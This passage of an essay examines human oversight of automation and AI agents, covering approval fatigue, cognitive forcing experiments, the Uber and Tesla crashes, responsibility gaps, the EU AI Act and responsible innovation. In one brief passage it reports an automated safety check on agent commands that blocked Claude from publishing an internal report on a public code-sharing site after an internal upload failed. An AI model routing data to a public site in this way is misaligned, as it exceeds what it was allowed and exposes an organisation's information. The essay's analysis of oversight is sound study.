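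The loop could arise without anyone intending it, but it is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues don't report a case of it. Companies can prevent it by comparing approvals with an independent measure of quality, such as how often someone later has to repair the code. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such audits.

They add that companies increasingly train models on feedback from other AI models, which they see as a further reason to doubt that human feedback will correct the agents' faults. But using AI feedback also makes the loop less likely, since careless human approvals can't affect training if companies don't use them.

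### Eight thousand imagined risks

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) covers workplace agents well beyond programming. It classifies 1,782 of its 8,356 risk scenarios (21.3 percent) as "capability erosion", the loss of workers' skills and of their ability to oversee an agent. In 1,420 of these scenarios, workers had stopped questioning, checking or independently judging the agent's output.

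A small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, wrote all 8,356 scenarios. The researchers gave it descriptions of 2,078 computer-based job tasks from a US government database and asked for up to five risks for each. Their prompt described where risks can arise, including in how people interact with agents. Forty-five workers from ten occupations then each rated the plausibility of ten scenarios about their own job, giving an average score of 4.03 out of 5.

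The 21.3 percent therefore measures how often a model generated this kind of risk, and La Malfa and colleagues caution against reading it as a real-world frequency. A different prompt might have produced a different share. They also found that 97 percent of the capability erosion scenarios involved an agent that assisted a worker instead of replacing one. That is almost true by definition, because a worker who no longer takes part in a task can't become worse at overseeing it. The scenarios are a useful list of problems to look for, but they aren't evidence that those problems are common.

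### Making people think first

Mitchell and colleagues list many measures that might keep supervisors alert, such as having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested a version of this online with 199 people. From pictures of meals, participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI offered advice, which was wrong about the ingredient in a quarter of cases.

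Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others saw the advice only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. Researchers call these measures "cognitive forcing functions" because they are meant to make people think before accepting an answer. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

| What participants had | When the AI was wrong | On all questions |
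|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Advice and explanation at once | 8% | 56% |
| A forcing measure | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed its choice of ingredient 64 percent of the time if they saw the advice immediately and 48 percent of the time with a forcing measure. Even with a forcing measure, they did much worse on these questions than people with no AI.

The forcing measures barely changed overall accuracy, which suggests that people also rejected some good advice. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72 percent of the time with immediate advice and 67 percent with a forcing measure. Forcing measures are therefore most useful where following bad advice does much more harm than ignoring good advice, such as when a command could delete a company's records.

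Buçinca and colleagues also report that people disliked the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the evidence for this is mixed. People found the forcing measures more complex, and those who liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. But when people rated whether they would like to use the system frequently, the forcing measures averaged 3.62 out of 5 and immediate advice averaged 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. Still, a company that chooses designs by user satisfaction alone might reject the ones that protect users best.

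The three forcing measures did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that recording one's judgement first works better than the other two. With a coding agent, that measure is practical mainly at the planning stage, where a developer can sketch a solution before reading the agent's plan. It would be impractical for each shell command if the agent ran thirty an hour.

### Changing the supervisor's job

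With gating, the agent stops for approval only before consequential actions, such as deleting data or releasing code to customers. In the session at the online shop, gating would remove most of the thirty requests and keep the one about the invoices. Similarly, the engineer with several sessions open reviews each action himself only when the work affects other teams.

Fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but the software has to identify which actions are consequential, and the mistaken deletion looked like routine tidying. Anthropic's testers also missed most of the dangerous commands even before they had seen many requests. A request to empty a folder should therefore list the files the agent would delete, so that the developer doesn't have to work them out from the command.

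In batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together. Eleven of the 21 developers in the *Hedwig* survey preferred check-ins at key milestones. Batch review works well for code, which the team can hold back until someone has reviewed it, but not for emails or payments, which the agent has already sent by the time of the review. Batches also have to be small enough for someone to read.

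Managers can also plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether the supervisor catches them. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a large test of this kind. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* describes how airlines similarly put faults into simulator sessions to give pilots practice at diagnosing problems. Planted errors might also help supervisors detect real ones, because people are worse at noticing things that rarely happen.

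A few planted errors give only a rough measure of a supervisor's attention. Someone who catches 10 out of 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results in performance reviews. Supervisors might also get better at spotting planted errors without getting better at spotting real ones.

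Rotation gives supervisors a rest by moving them to other tasks. A half-hour break fully restored detection in Mackworth's clock experiment, so rotation should help people who handle a stream of routine approvals. It is less suitable for the final review of a program, because the replacement would first have to learn what the original developer wanted. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which would give them practice as well as rest.

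Finally, an organisation can assign approval of a feature to someone other than the developer who wants it finished. This removes a conflict of interest, but an independent reviewer knows even less about what happened during the session. Independent review also adds work for people who may already have too much. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a programmer who described a backlog of unreviewed changes because agents were producing code faster than people could check it.

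### Will the problem solve itself?

People may learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. The 13 observations and 99 survey replies in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) suggest that experienced developers plan carefully and supervise actively, even if they don't always read the code. According to The Decoder, new users of Claude Code let it run without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, at 9 percent of steps compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to be moving, sensibly, from approving every step to intervening when something looks wrong.

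Mitchell and colleagues reply that following an agent through a long plan is much harder than judging a search result, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt. The second problem is more serious. The developers in the 2025 study kept control partly by giving agents only a few tasks at a time and keeping complex work for themselves. Someone who now gives complex work to several agents has neither protection. More frequent interruptions help only if people interrupt at the right moments, and the usage figures don't measure whether they do.

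Better tools may be a more promising answer. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated check blocked 89.0 percent of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so adding their refusals would have raised the total to just 89.6 percent. Anthropic also reports that in one of its own sessions, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the check blocked the attempt. This evidence is a strong argument for no longer asking people to approve routine requests. In August 2026, Anthropic made the check the default on several of its subscription plans.

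But an automated check can recognise a destructive command more easily than it can tell whether a customer's order history should include refunds. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are needed but doubt that explanations and logs will be enough. The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues supports their doubt, since people who saw explanations immediately did worst when the AI was wrong. In their review, *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) also warn that detailed explanations can overload people and worsen automation bias.

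Anthropic's design also preserves a form of Bainbridge's irony. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval. The person then has to take over a session they may not have looked at for hours, just when the agent's actions have repeatedly failed the check.

Agents may also become so well aligned with what people want that they need much less oversight. Their work could then become safer even if people got worse at supervising them, just as flying became safer although pilots probably lost some skill.

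Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that alignment will go that far, and that laws and safety frameworks require human oversight now. They also argue that training on people's preferences won't produce well-aligned agents if those people have stopped judging carefully. Safer agents may still be possible, but somebody has to establish that an agent is safe enough to run unsupervised.

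AI agents now help build their successors. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic in August 2026, and that Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's model research and development under human supervision. If the human supervisors approve this work carelessly, they could miss errors in models that are meant to need less supervision.

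## Who is responsible when the human supervisor cannot intervene?

When a developer approves an AI agent's thirtieth request and the command deletes customers' invoices, the employer can point to the developer's click. Whether the developer deserves the blame depends on an argument with three premises:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they knew, or should have known, what was happening and could have prevented it.
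2. Automation can take away that knowledge and control.
3. Organisations often leave the same people formally in charge.

If all three are true, automation can expose people to blame that they don't deserve.

The first premise goes back at least to Aristotle, who excused what people do under force or through ignorance, unless the ignorance is their own fault, as a drunk's is. By the same reasoning, a reactor operator who can no longer steady the temperature by hand has a good excuse if the company never offered practice, but a poor one if the operator skipped the simulator sessions. The premise applies to blame but not to compensation, which employers usually owe to people their staff carelessly injure at work, even if the managers did nothing wrong.

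The second premise can be more or less true, because supervisors rarely lose all control. Most of Anthropic's testers let a dangerous command through, but a common mistake can still be blameworthy, as speeding is. Drivers can slow down at will, though, whereas supervisors can only partly choose to stay alert through hours of routine approvals. A person deserves less blame when it would have been harder to do better.

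Aviation illustrates the third premise. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) points out that US regulations make pilots legally responsible for an aircraft even while software is flying it, and that courts have consistently upheld this. The rule is useful because it leaves no doubt about who must act in an emergency. It becomes unfair only if people treat the duty to act as proof that the pilot could have succeeded.

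### Can a harm be nobody's fault?

When an operator could not have intervened, the designers or managers may still be responsible, for example because they left a valve's position off the main display or cut the training. However, Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. Those who make or operate a machine are traditionally held responsible for it because they can predict what it will do. A machine that learns keeps changing its behaviour, so nobody can predict it, even in principle. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

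The argument is too quick, because people can be to blame for actions they couldn't predict. A dog's owner may know that it bites without being able to predict whom it will bite. Engineers who can't predict a learning controller's next mistake can often measure how frequently it makes mistakes, and somebody decides that the rate is low enough to use the controller. A responsibility gap is more plausible when the controller fails in a way that careful testing gave nobody reason to expect.

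Philosophers have since divided responsibility into several kinds, any of which can be absent while others remain. One is culpability, or deserving blame, which is the subject of Matthias's argument. Others are the duty to explain oneself to the people affected, the duty to answer to public institutions, and the duty to prevent future harm. After an unforeseeable accident at a plant, nobody may be to blame, but a manager may still owe the injured an explanation and have to fix the controller.

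Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that people have many ways to hold one another responsible, including demanding answers and changes in behaviour. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) think the real danger is a gap in control. On their view, a harm that nobody could have prevented is an accident, and it is a mistake to look for someone to blame for it, but a person who deployed a machine that nobody could control may well be blameworthy for doing so.

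Much of this disagreement is about words. Both sides can agree that a careful engineer doesn't deserve blame for an unforeseeable failure, and that the company should still compensate the victims. Their substantive disagreement is about whether anything is still missing once the company has paid. A bereaved family may want someone to admit wrongdoing, which an insurance payment does not provide, but such an admission would be false if nobody did wrong.

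John Danaher goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he considers decisions in which every option seriously wrongs someone, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator. Whoever decides may carry guilt and blame for years, although there was no right answer. Danaher argues that letting a machine decide is sometimes worth it because it spares people this burden.

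His argument does not cover most failures of automation. The clogged heat exchanger, for example, had a right answer, which was to clean it. Even in tragic cases, somebody chooses the machine's rule, so delegation may only move the burden from a doctor at the bedside to a committee. That could still be an improvement, because the committee has more time and doesn't have to look at the patient.

### Blaming the nearest person

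A moral crumple zone is in a sense the reverse of a responsibility gap, because people find someone to blame, but it is the wrong person or only one of several people responsible. Elish (2019) developed the idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* from several well-known accidents and their media coverage. An *Observer* column, also called *Moral crumple zones*, gives the operators at Three Mile Island and the Air France pilots as examples, and quotes Elish as writing that the crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

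The two problems can occur together. When responsibility is spread among designers, managers and regulators, establishing what each of them did takes years, while the operator's mistake is often in the recordings on the first day. A company also has an interest in blaming the operator, because that lets it keep selling the system.

Famous accidents can't show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the cases in which a company took its fair share of the blame. The term "moral crumple zone" is also easy to overuse. Anyone who applies it to a person has to show that the person had limited control and got more blame than that control justified. An operator who had plenty of control and misused it is at fault, so the term doesn't apply.

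### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

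| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back its brakes for one second | About to look up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Returned control to her | Began to steer |

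Uber's software made no allowance for people who cross the road away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car braking violently at false alarms, and the car gave Vasquez no warning when the delay began. If the braking it was allowed to use could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard to lessen the impact.

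The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The system avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

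Vasquez could nevertheless have prevented the death. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in Arizona State University's law journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation, but Vasquez did not have to respond instantly. According to phone records, she had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds.

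Her lawyers gave a different account, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). They said she was looking at an Uber messaging program on her work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If they were right, Uber would bear more of the blame, because its own software would have distracted her.

Uber had made inattention more likely and harder to detect. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the video. It also had no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against complacency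 as contributing factors.

Prosecutors held only Vasquez criminally responsible. One told the judge that "the defendant had one job and one job only." They declined to charge Uber, which settled with Herzberg's family. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez and several people at Uber each knew enough and had enough control to prevent Herzberg's death, so this was not a responsibility gap. The idea of a moral crumple zone fits better, but only partly, because Vasquez deserved blame if she chose to watch a show. The unfairness was that she alone faced prosecution. A driver who had kept her eyes on the road while her mind wandered would have had a much better excuse, even though the car might still have killed Herzberg.

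### Tracking and tracing

The crash shows why putting a person in the driver's seat is not the same as keeping a car under human control. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a stricter standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** The system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts around it, so that if there is a good reason to stop, it stops.
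- **Tracing:** At least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

Neither condition requires anyone to operate the controls. A lift with no attendant can satisfy both, because it stops when someone blocks the door, and an engineer who understands it has taken responsibility for its safety.

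Uber's car failed the tracking condition because it did not respond in time to a woman in the road, which was a very strong reason to brake. It did respond to another human reason, Uber's wish to avoid false alarms. Applying the condition therefore requires judging whose reasons matter and which should take priority when they conflict. Few people would hesitate to put Herzberg's life first, but it is harder to say how many needless emergency stops, each of which could cause a rear-end collision, are acceptable to prevent one death.

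Tracing is harder to assess. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training and knew that she was responsible for taking over, but she did not control the braking rules or the staffing. The engineers knew about the delay in braking, and the managers knew that each car now had one operator. If nobody at Uber understood how dangerous these decisions were together, the tracing condition was not met. If one senior engineer did, it was technically met, although this did not help Vasquez.

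Tracking and tracing work better as design requirements than as a way to divide blame. To meet them, Uber would have had to fix the software and make someone responsible for the whole arrangement before testing it on public roads. But a court can't use them to decide whether Vasquez deserved half the blame or a tenth.

### When moral judgement goes out of practice

Meaningful human control depends on people having good reasons for a system to respond to. Vallor (2015) argues in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* that technology can weaken people's ability to recognise such reasons. Like manual skills, moral skills need practice, and on her account people cannot develop practical wisdom or a virtuous character without them.

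One of her examples is automated weapons. Soldiers who decide whether to fire have to learn to tell a fighter from a frightened civilian and to hold back when they are angry. If a machine selects the targets, they get less practice at both. An earlier paper, *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013), warns that the risk remains significant even with a "human on the loop", someone who supervises the machine and can stop it. Bainbridge's irony then applies to moral skills, because the supervisor would have to recognise a wrongful attack within seconds without having learned to make such judgements.

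Vallor also thinks technology could improve moral skills or create new ones. A manager who no longer calculates sales figures might spend the time finding out why someone's sales fell. Whether this happens depends on what the machine takes over and how people use the time it saves. She doubts that market and cultural forces currently favour the better outcome.

In *Tools of war and virtue*, Sigurd Hovd argues that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing good character. If an army replaces a panel that questions proposed strikes with software that approves them, the panel's former members may all be as wise as before, but their objections can no longer stop an attack there. Ethics training for individual soldiers would not restore that check.

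The two explanations are compatible, but both remain hypotheses. Moral skill is hard to test because people disagree about the right answers, but researchers could test what people notice. They could give managers a list of proposed dismissals in which one employee's poor figures came from a month of medical leave, and see who spots the problem. They could then repeat the test several years later, comparing managers who had used dismissal software in that time with managers who had not, to see whether this part of moral judgement declines with use.

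### Three people to send the bill to

The law can assign responsibility without settling these philosophical questions. Arizona's prosecutors treated the human supervisor as responsible, and California's did the same with an ordinary driver. After a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran a red light and killed two people in 2019, they charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter. NHPR describes this as probably the first felony case against someone using a partially automated car.

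Holding supervisors responsible gives them a reason to put their phones away, but it can't overcome the limits of human attention, and it does little to change the system they supervise. If only the driver is held responsible for a crash, a company can save a salary by removing the second operator while the driver and the public bear most of the added risk.

A second possibility is that the maker is responsible. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killing Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend (Insurance Journal, 2026). In August 2025, a Miami jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. WSHB, a defence law firm, calls it the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death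 tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million and found Tesla one-third responsible, so Tesla's share was roughly $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

Tesla had a strong argument that McGee was in control, because McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. The company also said that no car of that time would have prevented the crash. The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* discusses a 2016 video in which Tesla said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". The footage later turned out to be staged. Tesla can't easily argue in court that the driver was in charge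 after advertising the driver as a formality.

In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict and said that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly legal group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would create a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit makers' liability in such cases died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor could reintroduce it.

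Holding the manufacturer liable gives the company that can redesign the system a reason to do so, and dividing fault by percentage lets a jury blame a careless driver without excusing everyone else. But the verdict comes late, in this case more than six years after the crash, and a company that expects to win most cases may decide that paying for the others is cheaper than changing its cars.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must accept responsibility for how a car drives before the car can be authorised as self-driving. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", and prosecutors cannot charge them with offences such as dangerous driving for how the car drives itself. The user remains responsible for other duties, such as insurance and seat belts. If nobody in the car has to be ready to drive, a licensed operator takes on duties such as dealing with breakdowns.

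Regulators can fine the company or suspend its authorisation, and withholding important safety information from them is a crime. Marketing that could make people think an unauthorised car can drive itself is also an offence. Victims don't have to wait for anyone to prove fault, because under an earlier law from 2018 the insurer pays them first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

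Under the Act, the supervisor's problem remains, but it now arises at handover. When a car signals its user to take over, the immunity ends after a set period, whether or not the user has responded. The Act requires that period to be long enough for the user to prepare, and requires the car to cope safely if they do nothing. Since some drivers in takeover experiments fail to respond in time, much depends on how regulators apply these requirements.

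The immunity also covers only cars authorised as good enough to drive alone. McGee would not have had it, because a Tesla on Autopilot still needed a driver to watch the road, and neither would Vasquez, because her car was an unapproved prototype. People who supervise less capable cars can therefore still be blamed. That is reasonable if they can do their job, but the crash in Tempe casts doubt on whether they can. In 2025 the British government said it planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet tested it.

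### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act regulates oversight more directly. *Article 14* requires companies that develop "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

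The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. A hospital would break this rule, for instance, if it gave the job to a nurse who had no power to overrule the software.

Neither article explains how to keep an overseer competent. They don't require anyone to test whether overseers can still do the task without the AI, to give them regular practice or to limit how many cases they handle in an hour. Article 26 also leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources. A regulator could argue that the duty is a continuing one because someone whose skill has faded no longer has the "necessary" competence, but an employer could reply that the overseer passed a course when they were appointed.

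Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training had not prevented it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily address human oversight requirements of this kind. An inspector can quickly check that a stop button exists, but testing whether people press it when they should requires an experiment with realistic errors, which may need to be repeated when the software or staff change.

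Neither article applies yet. Most of the Act's high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in July 2026 an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The amendment also weakened a more general duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

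The two articles also don't settle who pays when oversight fails. A separate EU directive on product liability treats software as a product, so people harmed by defective AI will be able to claim against its maker without proving carelessness. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economic researcher Johannes Walter complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about AI once somebody is checking it. Ben Green, a technology policy researcher (not the Green who defined moral deskilling), makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight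 the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms, because agencies and vendors can promise that a human will catch the mistakes and blame that human afterwards.

Whether an oversight rule does harm in this way depends on what an agency would have done without it. Suppose that officials wrongly refuse 4,000 of every 100,000 benefit claims. A new algorithm would wrongly refuse 8,000, and human overseers would catch a quarter of these errors, leaving 6,000. If the agency would have bought the algorithm anyway, the overseers prevent 2,000 wrongful refusals. If the public accepted the algorithm only because of the promised oversight, the rule leads to 2,000 more wrongful refusals than before.

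Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should justify using one at all, show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence for public review and approval. This shifts the burden from an employee, who can only object to one decision at a time, to the institution, which can refuse to buy a bad system.

The best reply is that oversight does more than catch individual errors. An overseer who misses most mistakes may still notice after a month that the software keeps refusing people who have recently moved house, and can have it switched off. People wrongly refused also need someone with the authority to hear their appeal. The AI Act also sets accuracy and risk management requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 14 presents oversight as a way to deal with the risks that remain after these are met.

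This reply doesn't answer Green's demand for evidence. It is a sound argument against abolishing oversight, but he does not propose that. Under the AI Act, the developers of most systems in the listed uses will assess their own compliance, with no public vote and no explicit duty to show that overseers catch errors in practice. Regulators could ask for such evidence, because the Act requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". If they accept a job description and a stop button instead, the overseer will, much like Vasquez, be assigned a single task with little proof that a person can do it.

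## What does responsible research and innovation ask for?

Overseers who can't do their jobs have usually inherited systems that other people designed, bought and installed. Once a system is in place, giving its overseers a better display or regular practice may mean rebuilding part of a plant or renegotiating a contract. Designers could have made these changes cheaply at an earlier stage, but nobody had yet seen the system's overseers fail.

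In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people at first know too little about a technology's harmful effects to justify controlling it, and that by the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is largely an attempt to deal with this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma. But Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that writers on RRI cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work.

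A technology gets harder to control for social as well as technical reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how people and institutions adapt to a technology, and how groups with an interest in keeping it then obstruct attempts to change it. A chemical company that automates a reactor may cut shifts, and the last operators who ran the reactor by hand will eventually retire. Giving operators some control again would then require new staff and training as well as new equipment, and the manager who promised savings from the automation would probably object.

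Collingridge's main remedy was to choose technologies that are easy to correct, instead of trying to foresee everything. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". Suppose a company can build a reactor whose cooling valve only the computer can move, or pay £1 million more for one whose valve operators can also move by hand. If full automation turns out to be a mistake, correcting it costs £20 million with the first design and £2 million with the second. The second design saves £18 million if there is a mistake, so it is worth the extra £1 million if the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 18, even if the company doesn't know what the mistake will be.

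Some technologies are hard to make flexible. Collingridge studied nuclear power, high-rise housing and the US space shuttle, and found that large, expensive projects with long lead times can bring economies of scale but are very costly to correct. He concluded that society should avoid decisions it can't take in small steps. That rule would also exclude some useful technologies.

Automation is an easier case than a wholly new technology, because people can learn from similar past decisions. A designer may not foresee that a particular heat exchanger will clog, but after forty years of research on Bainbridge's ironies, there is good reason to expect that operators who only watch the reactor will be slower to take over. The dilemma is therefore a poor excuse for ignoring the operators' position during design.

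### From blame to care

The usual way to hold innovators responsible is to wait for harm and then ask who caused it, as the courts did after the crashes in Tempe and Key Largo. RRI adds a responsibility that starts before any harm and is shared by researchers, funders, companies, regulators and the public, among others.

René von Schomberg, then an official at the European Commission, proposed one of the two best-known definitions of RRI in 2011. He described it as a transparent, interactive process in which innovators and other members of society respond to one another. The aim is to make both the innovation process and the products that reach the market ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable.

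Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published the other definition in *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013). It describes looking after the future through "collective stewardship" of today's research and innovation, as quoted in a summary of the paper by the Bassetti Foundation, which promotes responsible innovation.

Von Schomberg's definition sets a standard for the result, and he based his account of what is desirable on values that European countries had already agreed on in the EU's treaties, such as sustainable development. Stilgoe and colleagues instead left people to work out together what kind of future they wanted. A data-analysis tool that saves a chemical plant energy but leaves its operators out of practice is a hard case for both approaches. The treaties include both sustainability and safe working conditions but don't establish which matters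 more here, and people who discuss the question may not reach agreement.

Neither definition makes accountability unnecessary. *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age* describes responsible behaviour as "less about accountability and liability, and more about care and responsiveness". Genus and Stirling complain that most writing on RRI neglects accountability. Their complaint is fair, because people who share a responsibility can each leave it to the others. Designers, managers and funders may all agree to care about operators' skill, for example, but someone still has to be responsible for booking simulator time.

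### Anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness

Stilgoe and colleagues divided responsible innovation into four dimensions and argued that institutions should commit to all of them together instead of picking the convenient ones.

Anticipation means thinking systematically about what could happen, including effects that nobody intends. The aim is to prepare for several possible futures rather than predict one. Methods include scenario planning and technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects on society. The reactor's designers could write one scenario in which the controller fails in its first month, and another in which it fails after ten faultless years, when nobody on the shift has ever moved the valve by hand. The two failures would probably call for different training. A team fails at anticipation if it imagines only the intended use, exaggerates the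 benefits, or lists risks so general that they would fit any project.

Reflexivity means examining one's own motives, assumptions and limits of knowledge, and recognising that other people may see the problem differently. For example, the designers may have assumed that an operator with little to do will be well rested when an alarm sounds, without considering that the operator will also be out of practice. A team also fails at reflexivity if it discusses at length how to automate the valve but never whether to automate it. People are bad at noticing their own assumptions, so many of the methods use outsiders, such as social scientists who work in a laboratory and question its decisions as the researchers make them. Stilgoe and colleagues expect funders and regulators to examine themselves too. Genus and Stirling add that others need to be able to see and challenge this self-questioning.

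Inclusion means involving people whom innovators would otherwise leave out, early enough for them to influence the project's purpose. One method is the citizens' jury, in which members of the public hear evidence, question experts and reach a judgement. Others include focus groups, lay members on expert committees and design work with future users. The online meeting about the chemical plant's data-analysis tool failed the simplest test of inclusion, because no operators took part. If operators had attended but could comment only on the screen's colours, the meeting would still have failed the more demanding test of letting them influence what the tool was for.

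Responsiveness is the ability to change course when the other three activities reveal a problem, or when circumstances or public values change. A funder can set a stage gate, where a project must meet certain conditions before it continues. Researchers can agree to a moratorium, or engineers can design for a particular value, such as the operator's ability to take over. Responsiveness is easier to check than the other three, because an auditor can ask which decisions changed and why. A project doesn't have to accept every objection, but it isn't responsive if no objection could have changed its design, timing or purpose.

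The framework grew out of questions that people tend to raise in public debates about new technologies. These questions concern the products, process and purposes of innovation.

| Subject | Typical questions | Applied to the automated reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Who will benefit, who will bear the risks, and what don't we know? | Who could get hurt if the cooling fails after ten quiet years? |
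| Process | Who is taking part, and who will take responsibility if something goes wrong? | Did any operators help to design the display and the alarms? |
| Purposes | Why do this, who will gain, and what are the alternatives? | Is the aim a steadier temperature or a smaller shift? |

Ordinary risk assessment deals mainly with products. Questions about a project's purpose are more awkward, because the honest answer may be that it should not go ahead, and the people answering usually depend on the project for their jobs.

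### The SPICE balloon

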